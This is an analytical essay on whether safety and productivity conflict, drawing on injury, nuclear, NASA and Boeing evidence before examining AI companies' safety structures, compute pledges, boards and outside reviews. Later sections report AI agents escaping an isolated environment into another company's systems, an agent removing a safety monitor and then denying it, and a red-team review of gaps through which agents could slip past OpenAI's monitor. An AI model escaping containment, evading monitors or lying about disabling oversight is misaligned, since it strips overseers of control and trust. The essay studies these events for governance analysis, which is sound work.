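If safety and production depend on the same money, a company that suddenly has less of it should have more accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this with US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. These workplaces averaged about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5 percent higher.

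A correlation between debt and accidents is weak evidence that debt causes accidents, because a badly run company may have both large debts and many accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons largely unrelated to safety, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Change in cash | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
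|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | More for companies with profits abroad | −8.7% | Unclear in one analysis that compared workplaces in the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Less for companies with large debts due | +11.9% | Injury trends differed between the groups beforehand |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–2009 | More for oil companies' other businesses when the price rose | −8.4% | Only 19 affected companies |

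These estimates are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is a larger change than the events caused. The tax holiday lowered injuries by only about 2.4 percent, and Cohn and Wardlaw scaled this up. Still, the results from three unrelated events with different weaknesses all agree in direction, which is fairly good evidence that a shortage of money causes injuries.

This supports the premise that safety and production share a budget. It doesn't show that a company must produce less to become safer, because the tax holiday gave companies more money for everything. Cutting safety spending may even reduce a company's value. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, and they estimated that an injury costs about $99,000. They are cautious about saying that injuries lower a company's value, since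 poor management could explain both. But a company that needs cash this year may cut safety spending anyway, because the benefits of safety arrive slowly and are hard to measure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) likewise finds that workplaces become less safe when creditors press a company to cut costs.

More money does not always improve safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules in US metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices rose. A higher price makes every hour of production more valuable, so stopping to fix a hazard means giving up more revenue. When the mines received extra cash without this added reason to produce, injuries fell. Today's leading AI companies are probably more like a mine in a boom than a factory short of cash, because they have plenty of money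 but lose a lot by waiting.

### Inspections and the cost of being safe

Outside inspectors can make a company safer without its managers taking the initiative. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

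The state chose companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not know which companies it had chosen from, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves, according to a US Department of Labor review. The department rates the evidence of cause as moderate. A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined a federal programme that allocated some of its inspections at random. It found a similar effect, with 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting its inspections better.

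The evidence that inspections had no effect on output is weaker, because a small loss of sales could easily go undetected among 409 inspected companies. Inspectors most likely found hazards that companies could already have fixed cheaply, so the companies gave up very little by fixing them. Much stricter safety measures might have cost them more.

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and reports that safe ones were significantly less likely to survive. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organisations with injury claims lasted up to 56 percent longer, and the effect was strongest among large, old companies. The study was observational, and busy companies may both have more accidents and survive longer. The researchers could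 control for some differences between companies only by proxy. The results suggest that markets may not penalise unsafe employers, but they do not show that an unsafe company would have failed if it had become safer.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and price-regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to earn their revenue in the market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the transfers, even though the plants produced more electricity. Some people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

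An earlier version, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors and compares changes at the transferred plants with those at the other plants over the same years. The table shows the estimated effect of a transfer, first in total and then with output held constant.

| Safety measure | Total change | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
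| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

None of the total changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the changes in unplanned shutdowns and enforcement actions are significant after adjustment for output. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that safety did not get much worse than that it improved.

Even that improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several data and method problems in earlier studies and found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. They did not report that the transfers made the plants less safe.

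Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Under the old price rules, a utility could sometimes pass the cost of an outage to its customers. The new owners lost the revenue themselves, so they had more reason to prevent faults. The plants that later changed owners also had room to improve. They had produced less electricity than the others in the late 1990s, after long outages at a few of them. These plants may have been well short of the safety and output they could achieve together, in which case better management could increase both.

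In a summary of the published paper, Hausman (2014) says that the argument relies heavily on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The law limits how much an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so profit alone gives too little reason to prevent one. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown. An owner might prevent small faults that interrupt production but neglect the storage of used fuel, which does not affect output unless the regulator steps in.

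Congress had already changed the regulator's structure in the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) concludes that the split made plants safer, because reactors that were reviewed for longer before they could operate went on to have fewer safety events. A 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer events. At that rate, adding a year to a five-year review would mean about 7 percent fewer events, and the owner would wait a year longer to sell electricity. This is only indirect evidence about the split, because it concerns the length of reviews rather than who carried them out. It also suggests that some of the added safety required plants to start operating later.

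### Managing safety and production together

Pagell, Klassen and colleagues (2015), in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements*, studied 198 manufacturing firms and found that plants that managed safety and production in one system did not have to sacrifice either. They warn that a trade-off can appear when a company runs the two as "separate and unequal silos".

The firms were all in Ontario, Canada. At each one, the researchers surveyed an operations manager and a safety manager. They counted a firm as having a joint system if both managers gave high scores to practices such as joint planning and monitoring, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplaces that focus on both operations and safety can succeed at both*. The researchers took injuries from official claims records, but managers rated their own firm's cost, quality and delivery against its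 competitors'. The institute's *Employers that focus on both operations and safety* describes a companion analysis in which firms with a joint system did as well in operations as firms that put operations first. The researchers found no trade-off, but they also found no sign that safety and production improved each other.

The study cannot show that joint management caused the good results. It surveyed each firm once, and a well-run firm may have good planning, few injuries and satisfied managers for the same reason. Only 18 percent of the firms contacted took part, according to the Institute for Work & Health (2016), and firms with good safety records may have been more willing to take part.

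The study also does not settle what happens when a separate safety department has real power. Production managers can ignore a safety silo that is separate and unequal, and supporters of organisational decoupling want to make the safety side too strong for them to ignore. The study gives more support to joint planning of everyday work than to letting production managers decide whether the work is safe enough.

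Rasmussen saw separate safety departments becoming obsolete for a different reason. As regulators replaced detailed rules with general goals, safety would become one of several criteria in ordinary management decisions. But he added a condition: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A factory manager can count injuries. An AI manager has no equally good measure of whether a model might deceive its overseers, and merging safety into general management is riskier when managers cannot see how they are doing. (This is also the condition under which economists recommend splitting jobs.)

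### NASA's safety organisation

NASA lost two space shuttles in 17 years, and both disasters led to criticism of how it had organised safety. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for a delay because they feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that NASA had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

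The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually come to see the breach as normal. In her account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe because of how their organisation had presented the evidence to them over several years.

NASA lost a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come loose on most earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and had been largely silent before the accident.

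The board proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. These powers were meant to counter the normalisation of deviance, because the programme would no longer be able to reclassify a fault as normal by itself.

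NASA set up such an authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who appointed individual engineers to approve technical decisions. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced this with a system that worked through the engineering departments of NASA's regional centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the next shuttle because they were still worried about foam. Griffin overruled them, arguing that a delay would put more pressure on the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went ahead and returned safely.

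The reform changed who could object to a launch more than it changed who made the decision. Two senior officials openly opposed a launch and kept their jobs, which was an improvement on the silence before the Columbia accident. But the administrator, who was responsible for the schedule, still made the final decision.

After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been

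(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

or 68 percent. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting each shuttle in orbit, so even a clearer improvement would not have shown which change was responsible.

Oversight by a separate organisation can lose its independence too. When Airbus launched a more efficient airliner, Boeing came under pressure to update its 737 quickly. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and later made that software depend on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had its own budget and legal authority, was supposed to check the design, but it had come to trust Boeing and let the company's employees do much of the safety analysis. When the agency's engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them. Two of the new aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

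### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations seem to do dangerous work at high speed with very few accidents. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The group called these high-reliability organisations. Their staff train constantly, check each other's work and report small mistakes. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing, and in an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. If risk rises, such an organisation would rather stop operating than keep up its output.

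This research suggests that an organisation can be both safe and productive. According to a World Bank workshop held in October 1989, high-reliability organisations had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the safety boundary, which is very similar to Rasmussen's remedy. These organisations also make safety part of everyone's job, which favours integration, though many also have strong outside inspectors.

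The sociologist Charles Perrow, the best-known sceptic, argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for people to step in. Adding backups can make the problem worse because it creates more parts that can interact. Scott Sagan tested the two views in a history of US nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls that the military's safety record had concealed. He also found that officers had reasons to hide or reinterpret mistakes, so the organisation learned less from them than the optimistic view predicts.

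Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objects that reliability and safety are different. A part can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to a disaster, as the 737's software did when it responded to a faulty sensor. She and her colleagues also point out that the organisations in the original studies faced unusually little conflict between safety and their other goals. For example, an aircraft carrier on exercise can stop flying for an hour without losing business.

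The last objection matters most to the question of a trade-off. The Navy pays for the extra crew, training and equipment that make a carrier reliable, and no competitor can take its place by spending less. High-reliability organisations may be close to their frontier, with little waste, but getting there was expensive. An AI company could copy the habit of letting any engineer halt a training run, but it would be harder to copy the Navy's lack of competitors.

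### How far the lessons apply to AI

Barkett and colleagues find four conditions behind past disasters and argue that AI companies now have all four. Companies under pressure to release a model treat tests that could delay it as obstacles. They take the safe use of one model as evidence that the next, more capable one will be safe. Warnings from safety researchers may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft.

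AI companies show these conditions to some degree, but that doesn't establish that they are heading for a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions lead to failure. They also admit that a company that keeps revising its safety policy may be either lowering its standards or learning from experience.

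One proposed test for whether a company is learning or normalising deviance is to look at what makes its policy change. A company that is learning should change its policy when it discovers something new about safety, while one that is normalising deviance should loosen its policy when competition increases. By that test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause counts against the company, because it cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason. However, a single revision is not a trend, and a company that openly explains why it is changing a rule differs from one that no longer notices it is breaking the rule.

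Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not too new for older lessons to apply. They argue that before most major disasters, people in the organisation knew about the hazard and did not act on it. They add that safety depends on the whole system of machines, people and incentives, so a model can pass every test and still do harm in use. One of their examples is a program that helped US hospitals decide which patients needed extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, they cost less, and the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure would cause it.

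This is a good argument for studying AI as people use it, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody has yet seen. Engineers could measure the damage to a shuttle's seals after each flight, whereas nobody can inspect a model in the same way to find out whether it would resist its developers' control. A safety division has a much harder job when it does not know what damage looks like. Kroll and colleagues reject concern about hypothetical future AI because it draws attention away from present harms, but that is a view about priorities and does not show that older safety methods would work on future dangers.

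Older industries also learned from frequent small accidents. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's study had 353 employees and would have had about 15 injuries a year at the average injury rate. A manager there could see within a few years whether a new rule helped, though Levine and colleagues needed hundreds of companies to detect a 9.4 percent fall in injuries. There are only a few leading AI developers, so even if a new safety structure halved their chance of a serious accident, nobody could confirm it by counting accidents.

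AI developers have some smaller accidents to learn from. In July 2026, according to Barkett and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Aviation has ways to spread the lessons of such events. Pilots and mechanics can report mistakes anonymously without punishment, and a US investigation board independent of both the regulator and the industry publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend similar bodies for AI. These would cost little compared with delaying a release, and an accident at one company could then improve safety at the others.

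Regulators are the other main difference. The inspections in California and the improvements at nuclear plants both depended on outside authorities with legal power over the companies, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe the equivalent institutions for AI as embryonic. A reactor owner has a strong financial reason to fix a small fault, because the regulator can close the plant and stop its revenue. An AI company can often keep selling a model while it looks for a fix, so a similar fault may cost it almost nothing.

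## Separate safety structures in AI companies

AI companies have built most of their own safety structures because governments have only recently begun to regulate them. The companies have promised safety researchers a share of compute, set up committees that can stop a release, and written public benefit into their legal purpose. Some researchers have left to found organisations that sell no products.

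A separate safety structure is more than ceremonial if it leads a company to give up capability or revenue when it otherwise would not have. Few public decisions clearly pass that test. AI companies have sometimes given up revenue for safety, but in the best-known cases, executives who also run capability work seem to have made the decision.

### OpenAI's pledge of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, and the team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to expand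 that system's work.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders gave it far less through the ordinary budget, which they revised every quarter, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team told them that most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16*, along with OpenAI's denial that it saved better hardware for profitable work.

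The pledge was vague enough to allow very different schedules. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and gave examples of what it might mean. The table shows three possibilities, as shares of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
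| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

Under the last schedule, a team with 1 percent of the compute would have been exactly on track when OpenAI closed it after ten months. The announcement also said many other teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted their work as well.

OpenAI's leaders had a strong reason to delay. Suppose the company used half its compute for capability research and took the chips for the pledge from there. Raising the team's share from 2 to 20 percent at once would have slowed capability research, under Gan's elasticity, to

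√(32/50) = 0.80

or 80 percent of its previous pace. But the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, and the company was growing fast. If its total tripled in a year, the promised chips would have made up less than 7 percent of the new total, and providing them would have slowed capability research by only about 5 percent. This makes it harder to excuse the company for never keeping the promise. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

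Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman.

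Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing of models in development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a reasonable case for integration, but it does not explain why the company had promised the separate team so much compute less than a year earlier. Leike later told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

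After the pledge, the people who ran the rest of the company still controlled the chips. They approved or refused each request, and the team relied on Sutskever's influence to argue for its share. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after Sutskever lost that influence in November 2023, although one said they had existed from the start. The team did publish research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but there is no sign that OpenAI had to give up any capability it wanted because of the team's budget. Since OpenAI never set up the protected budget it announced, the episode is poor evidence about how such a budget would work.

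### The power to stop a release

A safety review can fail because somebody skips it. The New Yorker reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required review. Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during many hours of briefing. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it from an employee who approached her as she left a meeting.

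OpenAI has since given more formal power to its board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 the company removed Altman from the committee and said the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. The committee gained further protection in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

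These formal powers are strong, but it is unclear whether the committee has used them. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. A company may have good reasons to keep details of an unreleased model secret, but it could still publish each year how many releases the committee had objected to and how many of those the company had then changed.

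The committee also needs to know what is happening inside the company. OpenAI uses an AI model to review its internal agents' actions and flag signs of misalignment for people to check. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, it let two outsiders test this system, one from Redwood Research and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their unusually deep access. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

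They found a number of weaknesses that an agent could in principle have used to avoid the monitor. They also found gaps in what it covered. As Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports, between 75 and 94 percent of the traffic from agents running OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal coding agents the figure was 99.2 percent, but from May to July a fault left about a tenth of that traffic unchecked. The monitor therefore covered roughly

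0.992 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent of what those agents did. It did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, at all when the review began. The outsiders could not check whether any agent had taken advantage of the fault.

These gaps mattered because OpenAI's agents had started to interfere with their own supervision. In October the company disclosed that one agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

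OpenAI's staff had found the fault in coverage before the evaluators arrived, and they fixed it during the visit. The company says it has also patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this. In October OpenAI said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest. The review dealt with real problems and some changes followed, but fixing software and running a monitor more often cost a company far less than postponing a product, and nobody has publicly linked a release delay to the findings. The evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and had no power to make the company act on it.

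### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models, then pays or invites outsiders to criticise the assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on claims about capability, alignment and safeguards. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards, which it thinks would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing.

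METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

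Safety that comes from limited capability disappears as capability grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. If the three are independent, the risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percent. Now suppose that the next model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and that its alignment and safeguards are exactly as good as before. The risk rises to 2.5 percent, which is 50 times as high. If METR is right, Anthropic's low risk in the summer of 2026 was therefore weak evidence that its safety structures worked. They had not yet had to protect anyone from a model capable enough to do great harm.

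METR had reached a similar view of an earlier report. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. It would probably have disagreed with only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey whose summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded by later evidence that the model could not do such research in key fields.

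In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR now thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, and it had changed the threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

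How much an outside reviewer can check depends on the terms of the review. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. METR had much greater access in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

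That is a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic could help its rivals do the same. But competition over capability then limits what the public can learn about safety. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and describe most of it. A regulator bound to secrecy could see the evidence without passing it to competitors, and unlike METR, it might have the power to act on it.

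### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a legal duty to benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company and had no duty to its investors. In its charter, OpenAI also committed to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building AGI first.

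The promise stayed in OpenAI's charter, but an investment deal with Microsoft soon weakened it. Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, had put the clause at the top of a list of safety demands during the negotiations. The New Yorker reports that he then found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to keep part of the promise. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

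OpenAI's board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being consistently candid. Sutskever, then a director, had collected about 70 pages of internal messages to make the case against him. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

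OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the decision was reversed within a week. It could have cost the company most of its value. Staff could leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board in control of very little. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The crisis was a limited test of safety oversight, because the board questioned Altman's honesty rather than objecting to a particular model, and it barely explained itself in public. Directors who could point to a dangerous test result might have kept the support of more employees. Employees' power to leave can restrain a company's leaders as well as protect them. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI executives had once discussed getting several countries to compete to fund the company, but abandoned the idea after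 a number of employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he did not mean it seriously.

In 2024 OpenAI began planning a new structure in which its nonprofit would give up control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's legal purpose. This is the clearest case of OpenAI's legal purpose changing a major decision, and it did so because officials outside the company could enforce it.

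Investors gave up little in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which removed the limit on their profits and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors but held only 26 percent of the shares. According to The New Yorker, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To overrule the company on most decisions, they would therefore have to overrule a board they run themselves.

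### Why caps and missions rarely bind

A profit cap has no effect until profits reach it. An investor who put $10 million into OpenAI under a cap of 100 times could have received up to $1 billion, and until then had the same reasons as any other shareholder to want fast growth. By the time a company is valuable enough for the cap to matter, it may need so much new money that investors can demand that the cap be removed. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if the company did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. Frontier developers need more money every year, which makes a cap harder for them to keep than for a company that no longer needs to raise money.

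Shareholders who care about the public can still sell their company to a buyer who does not, a problem the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift" in 2017. Suppose a bidder offers the shareholders of a careful AI company $1 billion more than their shares are worth, and plans to skip safety tests that would prevent $3 billion of harm to the public. Someone who owns 0.01 percent of the company gains $100,000 by selling. Her sale hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so she can take the money without feeling responsible for the harm. If all the shareholders think this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them might have rejected it in a vote.

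A 2025 Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to AI companies. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position during the 2023 crisis. Each could lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, and no single signature on the letter demanding Altman's return decided the outcome.

Few people can hold directors to a public mission. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors of such a company balance profit against its public purpose, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million.

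The law on public benefit corporations lets directors refuse a profitable release but does not require them to, so whether they refuse depends on who they are and who can replace them. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation by May 2024, about a year after its founding.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

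Anthropic uses a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to help choose its directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their combined expertise covers AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to the cover page of Anthropic's registration statement, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares. It could therefore in principle install directors who would stop a release or dismiss the chief executive.

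Other classes of shares limit what the trust controls. The table is based on the cover page's description of who will be able to vote after the share offering.

| Holder | What the holder can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| Company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None from these shares |
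| Employees, through a special class | Certain limited matters | None from these shares |
| Ordinary public shareholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |

Outside investors cannot outvote the founders in a general vote, even if they all vote the same way. This protects Anthropic from the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described and prevents investors from removing Amodei for delaying a profitable model.

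Anthropic's governance structure does not separate safety from the people who run capability work. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, and both belong to the founders' company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The cover page is consistent with that reading, since it gives employees a special vote on limited matters and describes the trust as only "generally" having its powers. However, it does not give a procedure for overruling the trustees.

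When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Such an override is a sensible precaution against foolish or corrupt trustees, but its effect depends on who holds it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given it to the same kind of alliance of leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust would then depend on support from either the founders or the employees, and would be weakest when it tried to stop something both groups wanted.

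Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it chose in 2024 and 2025 fit that description. Jay Kreps runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix. Experienced executives may be very good at questioning a chief executive, but they would depend on Anthropic's own researchers to explain the dangers of a model. There seems to be no public example of the trust overruling management.

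### What restraint has cost Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

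Amodei had defended the company a few weeks earlier, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made similar criticisms. Amodei argued that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that rivals pay much more attention to a company at the frontier. He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these included delaying the release of Claude Mythos, filtering biology requests very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Anthropic also gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

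Calvin's contrary evidence includes Anthropic's huge purchases of compute, its use of Claude to speed up AI research, and compliance rules with no binding provisions on its internal use of models. He also criticised a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, that the company needed flexible policies, and that it could have handled the letter and some other matters better.

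Both lists can be accurate, because they support different claims. Amodei's list supports the claim that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. A delayed model earns nothing until its release, and a strict filter turns away some paying biologists. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left the company no choice in several cases. Calvin's list and the November statement support the claim that such restraint has not stopped Anthropic from developing more capable models as fast as it can. A company can do both, and whether it then counts as safe depends on how dangerous those models are.

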